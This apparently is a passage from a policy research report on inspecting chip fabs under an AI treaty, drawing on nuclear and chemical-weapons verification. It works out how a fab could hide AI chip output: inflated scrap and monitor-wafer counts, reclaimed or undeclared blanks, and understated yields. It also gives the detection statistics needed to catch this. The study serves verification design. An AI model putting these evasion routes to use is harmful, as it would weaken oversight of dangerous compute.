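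That access collapsed after the military attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. According to the IAEA (2025), Iran sent no accounting reports on any of its nuclear facilities between the attacks and 3 September. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power reactor on two days in late August, but not the enrichment plants. The agency warned that the longer it could not verify Iran's stocks, the greater the risk that it could no longer give assurances about them. Iran Watch, a website that tracks the country's weapons programmes, notes that the IAEA has also been unable to monitor centrifuge production since early 2021. If Iran made 10 percent more centrifuges than it installed at declared sites up to May 2025, it would have more than 1,300 extra.

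The longer record suggests that states have preferred to cheat outside inspected plants. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the IAEA's older system, which concentrated on declared sites, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and that Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections. He found no known major failures after governments strengthened the system. Fordow began as a secret site, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges in roughly 32,000 square feet. Either inspections made declared plants too risky to misuse, or some misuse went undetected, and we cannot tell from the record which explanation is right.

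### Chemical plants that can make many things

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 member states and covers a much larger industry. It sorts chemicals into three schedules according to how dangerous they are and how much legitimate use they have. Schedule 1 contains chemical weapons, such as sarin, and some of their immediate ingredients, which have almost no other use. Schedule 2 contains chemicals with modest commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol, which can be used to make ink or mustard gas. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, which was a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

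The convention also covers plants that make none of these, which it calls "other chemical production facilities". Member states must declare a plant if it makes more than 200 tonnes a year of unlisted organic chemicals, or more than 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. Many of these plants make one product for a few weeks, clean the vessels and pipes, and then switch to another. They are the nearest industrial equivalent of a foundry, because their equipment is general-purpose and an inspector has to find out what the operator used it to make.

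The convention sets the terms of a visit. For Schedule 2 plants, the OPCW must give at least 48 hours' notice before inspectors reach the site, and the inspection can last up to 96 hours. For Schedule 3 plants and other chemical production facilities, the notice is at least 120 hours and the inspection lasts no more than 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. Inspectors check that the plant matches its declaration and that there is no sign of Schedule 1 chemicals. The OPCW (2025), in its report for 2024, gave these figures:

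| Type of site | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Share inspected | Inspector days per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 3% | 10 |
| Other chemical production facilities | 4,441 | 137 | 3% | 8 |

At that rate, the OPCW would take about 32 years to inspect all the other chemical production facilities, and because the selection is partly random, inspectors would visit some twice in that time and others not at all. The number of industry inspections has also fallen, from 241 a year between 2015 and 2019 to about 80 in each of the first two years of the pandemic and 200 in 2024. In March 2026, the UK government called for a return to 241 in its *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026).

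Inspectors rarely take samples. In 2024 they did so in only 6 of 200 inspections, and in the other 194 they had to rely on looking around, reading records and asking questions. The number of inspections with sampling fell from 11 in 2015 to 6 in 2019, and was zero in 2021 and 2022. When inspectors do take samples, they can analyse them on site with a gas chromatograph and a mass spectrometer, instruments that separate a mixture and identify its components. They then compare the results with a database that held mass spectra for 4,711 chemicals at the end of 2024.

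The problems inspectors found in 2024 were mostly with paperwork. None of the 200 inspections left an unresolved uncertainty about compliance, although 11 raised issues that needed further attention. In 108 inspections, inspectors recommended that the state add information to its declaration. On three occasions, they arrived at a plant and found that it did not need inspecting because the state had declared it by mistake.

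Both the exporting and the importing country must report shipments of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above a certain size, so that the OPCW can compare the two reports. For 2023, it compared 807 shipments and found discrepancies in 567, or 70 percent. Most are probably clerical errors, but so many false alarms would make a real diversion hard to notice. For Schedule 1 chemicals, which hardly anyone trades, both countries reported 28 of 29 shipments. Comparing reports seems to work when there are few shipments and both countries take care over each one.

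The OPCW has a stronger power, the challenge inspection, in which one member state demands an urgent inspection of a site in another. No state requested one in 2024. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) studied 33 arms control treaties and observe in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that states tend not to use this right when the suspect has a powerful ally. They suggest that an AI agreement should trigger inspections automatically when monitoring finds an anomaly, so that no government has to make the accusation.

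Syria is the clearest example of a false declaration. It joined the convention in 2013 and declared its chemical weapons, but inspectors soon found gaps in the declaration. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reported 26 outstanding issues, of which only 7 had been resolved, and estimated that more than 100 locations might have been involved. Much of the recent progress followed the fall of the Assad government in December 2024, when the new authorities let inspectors into undeclared sites and handed over more than 50,000 pages of documents. But inspectors still lost some evidence. In August 2025, former weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Security problems delayed the visit, and the OPCW asked Syria to keep the cylinders where they were. When inspectors arrived in January 2026, they learned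 that someone had removed the cylinders a month earlier and reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard.

### Which tools would work in a fab

An inspectorate for fabs could borrow the outline of nearly all these methods, but some would lose most of their value. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 IAEA tools with possible equivalents for AI models and data centres, and notes that many depend on measuring nuclear material. It rates an itemised inventory of data-centre hardware as currently having low feasibility because no authority can demand one. A fab's declaration would face the same obstacle, and the physical differences between fabs and the plants these methods were designed for would add others.

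| Tool | Equivalent in a fab | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Material balance | Counts of blank, unfinished, scrapped and finished wafers | The count does not show what the fab printed on them |
| Significant quantity | A number of hidden wafers or dies that inspectors must not miss | A worrying number of chips is a tiny share of output |
| Short-notice hall visits | Unannounced cleanroom visits | Switching to an AI chip requires no visible rebuilding |
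| Swipe samples | None; masks and production records come closest | Printing leaves no lasting residue that identifies the design |
| Load cells | Automatic wafer counters | An AI wafer weighs about the same as a phone wafer |
| Online enrichment monitor | A device that images wafers on the line | The image contains the customer's design |
| Seals and cameras | Seals on stored masks and wafers, cameras at exits | Wafers in production must keep moving and are easy to carry |
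| Mailbox | A log of each lot, filed as it starts | Inspectors must still recognise a lot that is missing from it |
| Chemical sampling | Comparison of dies with a library of known designs | A new, unregistered design matches nothing in the library |
| Matching trade reports | Comparison of foundry shipments with packagers' receipts | Both companies may answer to the same government |

The largest difference is that enrichment is a property of the material itself. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 have different masses and emit different radiation, so a laboratory can measure their ratio in a speck of dust without knowing anything about the plant that produced it. The ratio is a single number, and the operator has already declared what it should be. A phone chip and an AI chip are made of the same silicon and differ in the pattern of their billions of microscopic features. To tell one design from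 another, an inspector has to look at that pattern and have something to compare it with.

This also makes secrecy harder to manage. An IAEA inspector can leave the centrifuge casing closed because the evidence is in the gas, but in a fab the evidence is the customer's design, which the foundry has promised to protect. Managed access, which lets the host hide what inspectors do not need to see, is simpler when the secret and the evidence are separate.

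In another respect, wafers are easier to account for than uranium. Inspectors can count them individually, and fabs mark each one with a unique code, whereas uranium is a bulk material that must be weighed carefully and leaves residues in pipes. Counting wafers doesn't involve the unavoidable 0.2 percent error of measuring uranium, so in principle inspectors could insist on an explanation for every missing wafer. This advantage disappears once the wafers are cut up, because the number of failed dies varies from lot to lot.

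Fab inspectors would need to detect the loss of a much smaller share of output than enrichment inspectors do. Based on figures from Boyer and colleagues, a significant quantity is about 0.3 percent of the uranium-235 in a large plant's annual product. A single lot of wafers, which would matter under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, is about 0.02 percent of the model fab's annual AI production. A lot is also easier to remove. It contains about 3 kilograms of silicon, which one person could carry, while a significant quantity of uranium at 4 percent enrichment would more than fill a 2.5-tonne cylinder, which needs a crane or a cart. An agreement could set a larger threshold, but it would have to depend on how many chips would be dangerous, and experts have not settled on a number comparable to the mass of uranium in a bomb.

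A lot spends two to three months in the fab, which would help inspectors making short-notice visits. If they made 14 evenly spaced visits a year, they would come every 26 days, and any hidden lot would be in the building during at least two of them. With only four visits, a lot could enter and leave between them. Even when the lot was in the building, inspectors would have to find it among the 2,400 to 3,600 in progress across all the model fab's products. Inspectors in a centrifuge hall can look for pipes that have moved, but watching a fab's machines would not reveal which lot was hidden.

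Chemical inspection is a better guide to this problem than enrichment inspection, because a multi-purpose chemical plant, like a chip fab, looks much the same whatever it is making. But chemical inspectors search for substances on a fairly stable list. Sarin, for example, has no civilian use and its formula does not change, whereas AI chips change with each generation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect inspection rules for AI systems in general to need continual revision, because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, while the chemical convention's procedures have largely lasted since 1997.

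A fab inspectorate would, however, have far fewer places to visit. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors for some 5,000 sites, whereas so few fabs make advanced AI chips that the inspectorate could keep staff at each one permanently. The 1987 missile treaty set a precedent. Under it, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. A permanent team would avoid both the OPCW's five days' notice and the chance that a hidden lot would go through the fab between visits. The team would have to be good at detecting cheating, though. A secret advanced fab is much harder to build than a secret centrifuge plant, so a state that wanted to cheat would be more likely to do it in a declared fab.

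The two regimes also have different rules for the countries that matter most to AI. The nuclear treaty requires inspections only in states without nuclear weapons. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so the IAEA inspects only the civilian plants their governments offer for inspection. The chemical convention makes no such exception. UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, recorded that the OPCW made its 500th industry inspection in China in 2024. American and Chinese companies are therefore used to foreign inspectors in their chemical plants, although the visits are short and come with days of notice, and inspectors seldom take samples.

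## Would counting wafers in and out of a fab reveal hidden production?

A fab that starts extra wafers has to get the blank silicon from somewhere, and the finished wafers have to leave the building. Inspectors could look for both with a wafer balance, which applies the accounting of uranium inspectors to discs that they can count one by one:

missing wafers = opening stock + received − shipped − scrapped − used as monitors − closing stock

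Stock includes the blanks in the warehouse and the work in progress on the floor. Monitors are test wafers that the fab runs through its machines and never sells. If every entry is right, the result is zero. A positive result means that wafers are missing, and a negative one means that the fab holds or has shipped wafers it never declared buying.

A month at the model fab might look like this if wafers take an average of two and a half months to finish and the fab scraps 2 percent of them. The scrap rate is an assumption because fabs seldom publish theirs.

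| Entry | Wafers | Who records it | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 90,000 (15,000 blank, 75,000 in progress) | Warehouse staff, MES | Unfinished wafers move during the count |
| Received | 33,300 | Warehouse staff, wafer supplier | Deliveries that bypass the warehouse |
| Shipped | 29,400 | Shipping office, packager | A packager who confirms a false figure |
| Scrapped | 600 | Production engineers | Judgement about which wafers are beyond use |
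| Used as monitors | 3,300 | Engineers who look after the machines | Repeated use, poor tracking |
| Closing stock | 90,000 | Warehouse staff, MES | Unfinished wafers move during the count |

Inspectors can check the number of wafers the fab received and shipped against another company's books, and they can count the stock themselves. For scrap and monitor wafers, they would depend mostly on the fab's own engineers, so a cheat would probably falsify those two entries. The model fab could hide 300 wafers a month, or 1 percent of its starts, by raising its scrap figure by half or mislabeling about a tenth of its monitor wafers.

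### Scrapped wafers

*Yield Modeling and Analysis*, a set of lecture notes by Leachman (2014), lists two main ways that fabs lose whole wafers. Either the wafer is damaged, or a machine processes it wrongly, for example by skipping a step or running the wrong recipe. Engineers find processing errors through inspections along the line or an electrical test just before the wafer leaves the fab. A scrapped wafer may therefore be in fragments or be a complete disc that looks perfect, and an inspector could not tell by eye whether such a disc needed to be scrapped.

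Scrap can also jump without warning. In January 2019, TSMC discovered that a bad batch of light-sensitive resist had contaminated wafers at one of its fabs in Taiwan. According to TSMC (2019), the resist left a foreign polymer on 12- and 16-nanometre wafers, and staff noticed only later, when yields departed from normal. The company expected to lose about $550 million of revenue in the first quarter and recover it in the second by making replacements. In its annual report, TSMC estimated the loss itself at NT$3.4 billion, or roughly $110 million.

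TSMC's statement did not include the number of wafers scrapped. Press reports ranged from 10,000 to 30,000, but TSMC confirmed neither figure, according to AnandTech's *TSMC’s Fab 14B Photoresist Material Incident*. Even 30,000 seems low, because $550 million divided by 30,000 is more than $18,000 a wafer, several times what wafers of that generation are generally thought to have sold for. Either TSMC scrapped more wafers than the press reported, or the $550 million also included revenue from orders it had only delayed.

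TSMC also said that it scrapped more wafers than it first estimated, to protect the quality of what it delivered. The number scrapped was therefore partly a judgement, and some of the discarded wafers may have held working dies. Under an AI agreement, a fab could exaggerate a real accident to hide production. If the model fab reported 10,000 ruined wafers when it had lost 9,000, and the other 1,000 carried good AI dies, it would gain about 29,000 chips. Delayed orders and lost revenue would confirm that an accident had happened, but inspectors could not use them to estimate its size to the nearest thousand wafers. They would have to count the ruined wafers before the fab disposed of them.

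Some scrap wafers are reused instead of going to a furnace or a landfill. TSMC has worked with suppliers to screen, grind and clean scrap wafers and turn them into dummy dies. These are plain pieces of silicon that strengthen the package in CoWoS, TSMC's process for joining AI dies to memory. As of December 2025, TSMC expected to use them at three of its packaging plants. Fabs that do this have an ordinary reason to send scrap wafers off-site, and the silicon ends up at the kind of plant a cheat would need to package hidden AI dies. Inspectors would have to follow each wafer until the supplier had ground off its circuits.

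### Monitor wafers

Monitor wafers are harder to account for because fabs use so many and reuse them. Engineers run them through a machine to measure how thick a film it lays down, how fast it etches or how many particles it sheds, and to stabilize the machine before production resumes.

Published figures for how many test wafers a fab needs differ widely. ITRS's *Factory Integration* (2007), an industry roadmap, set a target for new monitor wafers of under 12 percent of wafer starts, falling to under 9 percent by 2014. For the model fab, those limits would be 3,600 and 2,700 a month. *The move to 300-mm wafers* (Jensch and Thomson, 1998) gave a range from one test wafer for every six product wafers to three for every product wafer, or 5,000 to 90,000 a month for the model fab. That range is old and includes reused wafers, and Thomson worked for a company that sold them. *Wafer Reclaim*,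 a handbook chapter, also puts use as high as tens of thousands of wafers a month, depending on the fab's capacity.

Much of the gap comes from reuse. A fab can clean a monitor wafer and use it again, move it to a less demanding test, or send it to a specialist firm that strips and repolishes it. The balance counts a monitor wafer as used up even though it still exists and may return to the fab.

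In 2008 the International SEMATECH Manufacturing Initiative, a chipmakers' research group, said that machines in fabs moved and tracked product wafers automatically, while staff handled monitor wafers by hand "with only minimal tracking" (Semiconductor Digest, *ISMI targets non-product wafer reduction*, 2008). To save money on silicon, the group proposed that fabs engrave a code on every monitor wafer, keep that code for the wafer's whole life, and track it with the software they already used for products. Inspectors would need the same system.

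Progress since then is hard to judge. IRDS (2023), a later industry roadmap, still lists reducing the use of monitor wafers and tracing individual wafers more fully among the industry's challenges. The newest fabs may track monitor wafers well, but there seems to be no public figure for how many go untracked.

### How many hidden wafers would be in the building?

A hidden wafer spends as long in production as a declared one, so there would always be some inside the fab. Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, gives the number. Over a long period, the average number of items in any system equals the rate at which they enter multiplied by the average time they stay:

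work in progress = start rate × cycle time

The average number of wafers inside a fab equals the number started each month multiplied by the months each takes to finish. The model fab starts 30,000 wafers a month and takes two and a half months to finish each, so it holds 75,000. If it also started 300 hidden wafers a month and took three months to finish each, it would hold another 900, enough to fill 36 pods.

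The fab could reduce the number of hidden wafers in the building by rushing them. The ITRS cycle-time targets for 2015 were 1.13 days per mask layer for an ordinary lot and 0.44 for a "hot lot", one of the roughly 5 percent that a fab moves to the front of each queue. At those rates, a chip with 60 mask layers would take 68 days in an ordinary lot and 26 in a hot lot. At 26 days, making 300 hidden wafers a month would put only about 260 in the building at once, enough to fill ten or eleven pods. Their speed would not look odd, because some declared lots would move just as fast.

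Inspectors could not find the extra wafers by applying the formula to the fab's declared figures. The hidden run would raise work in progress by about 1 percent, but an average cycle time 18 hours longer than declared would have the same effect. Cycle times vary by more than that for innocent reasons, because queues lengthen when a fab loads its machines more heavily.

A physical count would work better. Inspectors could compare the codes on the wafers with a declared list and ask about any not on it. They would have to count the wafers themselves, because if they copied the work-in-progress figure from the fab's records, the fab could leave the 900 hidden wafers out of both the deliveries and the stock, and the balance would still come to zero.

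### What should inspectors try to detect?

The detection goal for uranium specifies a mass and a deadline, but nobody has set a similar goal for fabs. Wasil and colleagues offer a general standard for AI agreements, which is that warning signs should appear before a country gains any meaningful advantage and should make a violation very likely to be detected. To turn this into a detection goal for fabs, negotiators would have to choose a number of wafers, a deadline, a chance of detection and a tolerable rate of false alarms.

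The number is difficult because the dies from a single wafer would exceed the 16-H100 limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. The table does the same calculation for larger production runs, again treating each hidden die as an H100 and assuming that the cheat finds memory and packaging for all of them. The last column shows how long the dies would take, running perfectly, to perform 10²⁴ operations, the threshold for the draft's training ban.

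| Hidden production | Working AI dies | Share of the fab's starts | Time to 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wafer | 29 | 0.003% of a month | about 13 months |
| 1 lot of 25 | 720 | 0.08% of a month | about 16 days |
| 300 wafers | 8,600 | 1% of a month | about 32 hours |
| 300 wafers a month for a year | 100,000 | 1% of a year | under 3 hours |

A detection goal of one wafer would fit the draft's limit on chips, but it is unrealistic for a wafer balance. The model fab uses more than 3,000 new monitor wafers a month, and a single unrecorded breakage would set off an alarm. A goal of one lot might be achievable if the fab tracked every wafer, including monitors, by its code from delivery to destruction, but not with the tracking that the 2008 article described.

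There is some case for a looser goal. Scher and colleagues argue that verification is practical partly because frontier AI development needs thousands of specialised chips. Three hundred wafers would supply thousands, so inspectors might aim to detect a hidden run of 300 wafers a month within three months of its start, while the first wafers were still in the fab or had only just left. The risk would be serious. By the draft's arithmetic, the dies from one month of such a run could pass the prohibited scale in a day and a half, and at 2025 prices the equivalent H100s would cost about $270 million. The looser goal would be defensible only if inspectors had other chances to find the chips, at the packaging plant or the data centre.

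### Adding up small shortfalls

Whether inspectors could meet that goal depends on how much the balance varies from month to month at an honest fab. Suppose that breakages and bookkeeping mistakes gave the model fab's monthly result a standard error of 300 wafers, and that inspectors raised an alarm at three times the error, or 900. If the fab hid 300 wafers a month, inspectors would have about a 2 percent chance of catching it in any one month and about a 24 percent chance over a year.

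Adding the months together makes hidden production easier to detect. After n months the hidden wafers total 300 × n, while independent random errors partly cancel and grow only as 300 × √n. At nine months the expected shortfall is 2,700 wafers, three times the standard error of 900, and inspectors have an even chance of raising the alarm. After a year the chance is about 68 percent. Mistakes in counting the stock matter less over time, because one month's closing stock is the next month's opening stock and any error in that count cancels when the months are added.

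Inspectors would not know when the cheating began, and a simple total of monthly shortfalls would include random error from the honest months before it. A cumulative sum chart handles this. Each month the inspectors add the new shortfall to a running total and subtract an allowance, here 150 wafers, resetting the total to zero whenever it falls below zero. An honest fab's total keeps returning to zero. A fab that hides 300 wafers a month raises the total by about 150 a month, so an alarm set at 1,200 would go off after about eight months on average. At an honest fab, the same alarm would go off about once in 28 years.

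Eight months is too slow for the goal, since by then the fab would have made about 69,000 hidden dies. To have an even chance of catching 300 hidden wafers a month within three months, using the simple total, inspectors would need records with a monthly standard error of no more than about 170 wafers. To have the same chance of catching one lot a month in that time, they would need a standard error of no more than 14. An agreement could therefore express its detection goal as a record-keeping standard that a fab must meet to be certified.

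These calculations apply only to wafers that the fab cannot explain. If it records 300 good wafers a month as scrap or as monitor wafers, the count balances and no shortfall accumulates. Inspectors could chart the scrap and monitor figures in the same way to detect a sudden rise. But a fab that had inflated them since its first declaration would show no rise, and the normal range for monitors is too wide for a comparison with other fabs to show whether its figure is inflated.

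### Blank wafers from outside the count

A fab could use reclaimed wafers to hide production from a wafer count. Jensch and Thomson describe how a reclaim firm strips every film and pattern from a used wafer, polishes it until its surface is comparable to that of a new test wafer, and sends it back. Suppose the model fab buys 3,300 new monitors a month but uses reclaimed wafers for 300 of its tests. It can then print AI dies on 300 of the new monitors, which Semiconductor Digest described as almost equal in quality to production wafers. If the fab records all 3,300 as used for testing, its recorded use matches its deliveries.

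Inspectors could follow every monitor wafer to the reclaim firm and back. SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, counted 20 such firms in its *Silicon Reclaim Wafer Market Forecast*, down from 29 in 2008, which is few enough to audit. The rules for engraved codes would need to be stricter than those the research group proposed in 2008, which would have let the reclaim firm engrave a new code when the old one was unreadable. Inspectors would then have no history for that wafer. They could also measure thickness, since polishing removes silicon and a wafer can survive only a limited number of rounds. An unusually thin wafer in a production lot would suggest that the fab was printing chips on reclaimed wafers.

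A fab could also buy undeclared blanks through a shell company or from a supplier willing to keep the sale secret. Global statistics would not reveal the purchase. SEMI's *Worldwide silicon wafer shipments increase 2 percent year on year* (2025) implies that the industry shipped about 2,900 million square inches of silicon in the first quarter of 2025, equal in area to about 26 million 300-millimetre wafers. Three months of hidden blanks would be about one part in 29,000 of that, and SEMI's total includes new test wafers as well as wafers meant for products.

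Inspectors would need each wafer maker to report its deliveries to each fab. They would also need to compare the wafers entering and leaving every fab the company owns, because it could order blank wafers for an older fab, record them there as monitor wafers and move them to the advanced fab. Supplier reports would be much less useful in China, which has its own wafer makers, than for a fab that buys its blank wafers abroad.

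Undeclared blank wafers would still spend two or three months in the fab. An inspector who personally counted the wafers on the floor in that time could find them even if every invoice was false, provided the fab could not move their pods out of the way during the count.

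## How many chips could be hidden in the yield figures?

A wafer balance cannot detect a fab that writes off working dies as scrap. A fab making AI dies could understate its yield by a lot without being caught, because the yield is low and hard for outsiders to predict.

### Why dies fail

Most failures come from small defects, such as a wire broken by a particle that landed on the wafer, or a connection between two layers that never formed. The average number of chip-killing defects per die is the die's area, A, times the defect density, D. For the model fab's AI die, that is 8 square centimetres times 0.10 defects per square centimetre, or 0.8.

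The simplest model assumes that defects land independently and are equally likely to land anywhere. *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* derives it by treating a chip as a very large number of components, each with a very small chance of failing. The number of faults then follows a Poisson distribution, and the yield is the chance of having none:

yield = e^(−A × D)

For the model fab this gives e^(−0.8), or 44.9 percent.

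Real defects tend to cluster, for example along a scratch. Ten defects spread over ten dies kill all ten, while ten defects on one die kill only that one. Clustering therefore leaves more working dies than the Poisson model predicts, and the same paper calls the model's predictions "badly pessimistic" for large chips. The usual correction lets the average number of defects vary from die to die, which gives the negative binomial model:

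yield = (1 + A × D/α)^(−α)

The cluster parameter, α, is small when defects cluster strongly. As α grows, the calculated yield approaches the Poisson yield. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), a cost model for processors built from several dies, describes the negative binomial as one of the most widely used yield models.

For small dies, the choice of yield model hardly matters. A 100-square-millimetre phone die at a defect density of 0.10 has a yield of 90.5 percent under the Poisson model and 90.6 percent under the negative binomial with α at 3. For the AI die, the negative binomial gives 49.2 percent and the Poisson 44.9, a difference of about 27,000 dies a month at the model fab. *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* treats clustering as negligible once α exceeds 4 or 5, but even at 5 the two models differ by about 17,000 AI dies a month. Inspectors would therefore need to know how the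 defects were spread, even if they knew the exact defect density.

### A false defect density

Suppose the model fab declared a defect density of 0.12 instead of the true 0.10. Its 10,000 AI wafers hold 640,000 candidate dies a month, and the Poisson model gives these results:

| | True figures | Declared figures |
|---|---|---|
| Defects per square centimetre | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Yield | 44.9% | 38.3% |
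| Working dies per month | 287,500 | 245,000 |
| Rejected dies per month | 352,500 | 395,000 |

The fab could keep about 42,500 working dies a month, five times as many as it would get from 300 hidden wafers. It would need no extra blanks, masks or machine time, and every wafer would be accounted for. If α were 3, the fab could hide about 37,000 a month with the same false yield figures.

A fab can hide more chips by slightly overstating its defect density when the die is large. Under the Poisson model, the share of working dies it could hide is 1 − e^(−A × ΔD), where A is the die's area and ΔD is the amount by which the fab overstates the defect density. Overstating the density by 0.02 defects per square centimetre hides 2 percent of the good dies for a 100-square-millimetre phone die and 15 percent for the AI die. Large dies are becoming more common. SemiWiki reported that TSMC's shipments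 of chips over 500 square millimetres were growing sixfold between 2022 and 2026.

A packager could also hide chips by understating its yield, though fewer. According to Semiconductor Engineering (2026), TSMC yields above 98 percent on its largest CoWoS packages. If the model fab's packager declared 96 percent when the true figure was 98, it could hide about 5,750 finished chips a month.

### What foundries publish about yield

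Published figures for advanced processes are too few and too vague to show that a declared defect density of 0.12 was false. In late 2019, when TSMC's five-nanometre process was still in trial production, AnandTech's *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020* calculated a density of about 1.27 from a test chip. The article noted that TSMC's paper was ambiguous about which test chip it meant, and that a smaller one would have implied 4.26. DV Hardware's *TSMC: 5nm has better yields than 7nm did at this stage* put the density between 0.10 and 0.11 by August 2020. Cutress (2020) reported in *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’* that the older seven-nanometre process had reached 0.09 three quarters after volume production began.

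TSMC has released less about its newest process. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* (2025) described a chart in which the two-nanometre process had fewer defects than its predecessors at the same stage, but the chart had no absolute values. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm N2 process node enters production this year* (2025) reported an average yield above 90 percent, but only for blocks of test memory, whose yield is a poor guide to that of a large processor.

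For Samsung, the main figures are press reports that contradict one another. 鲍, in *三星电子2纳米良率接近60%，剑指台积电力争科技巨头订单*, cited the South Korean outlet ChosunBiz, whose sources said that the yield of Samsung's first two-nanometre process had risen from about 30 percent in mid-2025 to nearly 60 percent in late September 2026. Earlier the same month, *Samsung бросает вызов TSMC* (2026) put Samsung's two-nanometre yield at about 80 percent. The first product made with the process was a phone processor. If it measures about 100 square millimetres, an AI die has eight times the area, and the disagreement becomes much wider:

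| Published figure | Yield of an 800 mm² die, Poisson | Yield of an 800 mm² die, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC 5 nm, late 2019 (1.27 defects) | under 0.01% | 1% |
| TSMC 5 nm, August 2020 (0.10 to 0.11) | 41–45% | 46–49% |
| TSMC 7 nm (0.09) | 49% | 52% |
| Samsung 2 nm, if the phone chip yields 60% | 2% | 7% |
| Samsung 2 nm, if the phone chip yields 80% | 17% | 24% |

These conversions are crude, since a phone chip can fail for reasons unrelated to its area, but they show that an inspector can learn little about a large AI die from a headline yield.

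SMIC publishes a good deal about its business but no yield for its advanced processes. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026) reported that it used 93.7 percent of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026. Outside estimates of its AI chip output therefore have to assume a yield. It is probably lower than TSMC's, because export controls keep EUV scanners out of China, and EUV prints fine patterns in fewer steps, with less chance of error, as Kwang and Lee explain in *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*

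The figures also change quickly while a process is new. In TSMC's chart, which ran from three quarters before mass production to six quarters after it, the defect density of every process fell sharply. If the model fab had reached 0.10 but still declared 0.20, it could hide about 158,000 dies a month, more than half of its working output. Inspectors could not simply apply another fab's curve, because TSMC attributes the speed of the fall to production volume and product variety, which differ between companies. Researchers who model chip costs face the same uncertainty, and *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (2026) uses a range instead of a single value for both the defect density and α of each process.

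Yield also varies between lots, but foundries do not normally publish results for individual lots. A full lot of the model fab's AI wafers has 1,600 candidate dies. If dies failed independently, chance alone would produce a standard deviation between lots of about 20 dies, or 1.2 percentage points, and clustered defects and drifting machines would add to that. Even if the standard deviation were 5 points, the average over 400 lots would have a standard error of only 0.25 points, or 1,600 dies. Variation between lots could not explain a gap of 6.6 points for a whole month, so the fab would have to claim a permanently lower yield than it really had.

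### Imperfect dies that still work

The model fab's figure of 287,500 working dies counts only dies without defects, but chip companies also sell dies with the faulty parts switched off. This suits AI dies because they consist largely of identical processing cores. Nvidia's H100, for example, has 144 such cores on its die and uses only 132. Cost models take this into account. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026), for instance, simulates yield module by module to estimate how many defective dies spare cores would make usable.

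Suppose 600 of the AI die's 800 square millimetres were divided into 60 cores of 10 square millimetres each, and the buyer accepted a die with up to two faulty cores. The other 200 square millimetres would have to be free of defects, which has a probability of e^(−0.2), or 82 percent. Each core has a 99 percent chance of being free of defects, so the chance that no more than two of the 60 are faulty is 98 percent. The usable yield would therefore be 80 percent, or about 512,000 dies a month.

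If the declaration counted only flawless dies, the fab could report its defect density and test results truthfully and still have 225,000 usable dies among its rejects, each with at most a thirtieth of its cores unusable. It would have to falsify only the record of their disposal. An agreement would therefore have to count a die as an AI chip whenever enough of it works to be useful, whatever the customer's standard is. Counting salvaged dies would also reduce the number the fab could hide by overstating its defect density. Declaring 0.12 instead of 0.10 would lower the declared usable yield from 80 to 76 percent and hide about 27,000 dies, compared with 42,500 if only flawless dies counted.

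Dies can also fail because they run too slowly or use too much power, even though every circuit works. Engineers call this parametric loss, and its size depends on where the company sets the pass mark. SemiAnalysis' *Samsung Electronics Cultural Issues Are Causing Disasters In Samsung Foundry* gives the example of Samsung's Exynos 2200 phone processor. Rumours put its yield as low as 20 percent, which SemiAnalysis thought too low. One of SemiAnalysis' sources said that about 80 percent of dies passed after Samsung lowered the performance targets and accepted higher power use. A cheat could instead set a strict pass mark so that good dies failed a correctly run test.

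### The inquiry at Samsung's foundry

The best-known allegation of false yield figures also concerns Samsung. In February 2022, the Korean outlet Infostock Daily reported that Samsung was investigating whether foundry executives had invented yields for the five- and four-nanometre processes (relayed in Wccftech, *Samsung Investigating Fraudulent 4nm Advanced Chip Technology Yields*). The inquiry also covered money meant for improving yields. An unnamed Samsung official said that the doubts arose because deliveries were falling short of orders. According to TechPowerUp (2022), the allegations extended to the three-nanometre process.

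When Wccftech covered the story, other outlets had not yet corroborated it, and Samsung said that such reviews were routine. SemiAnalysis found the reports credible because so many Korean outlets carried them, including claims that the foundry had lied to customers and to Samsung's chairman, but it acknowledged that some details were unverified. In April 2022, a Samsung vice president told investors that the five-nanometre process had reached a mature yield and that the four-nanometre process was back on its expected curve after a delay, as Park and Kim reported in *[Concall] Samsung Electronics "Foundry Yield Stabilization... Confident in Memory Superiority" (Comprehensive)*. Samsung does not appear to have published the inquiry's findings.

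If true, the allegations would show that a few managers could falsify yields for a time even inside their own company. But the managers allegedly overstated the yield, and customers eventually noticed that chips were missing. A fab hiding AI chips would understate its yield and could still deliver every chip its customers had ordered, so they would have no shortfall to notice.

Whether a customer would notice an understated yield depends partly on the contract. A customer that pays for each wafer loses money when good dies disappear, so it has a reason to question low yields. SemiAnalysis heard that Qualcomm and Nvidia had instead negotiated to pay Samsung for each working die. Customers with such contracts have less reason to care how many dies the foundry rejects, as long as their orders arrive.

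### Checking the rejects

The most direct check is to apply the wafer balance to dies:

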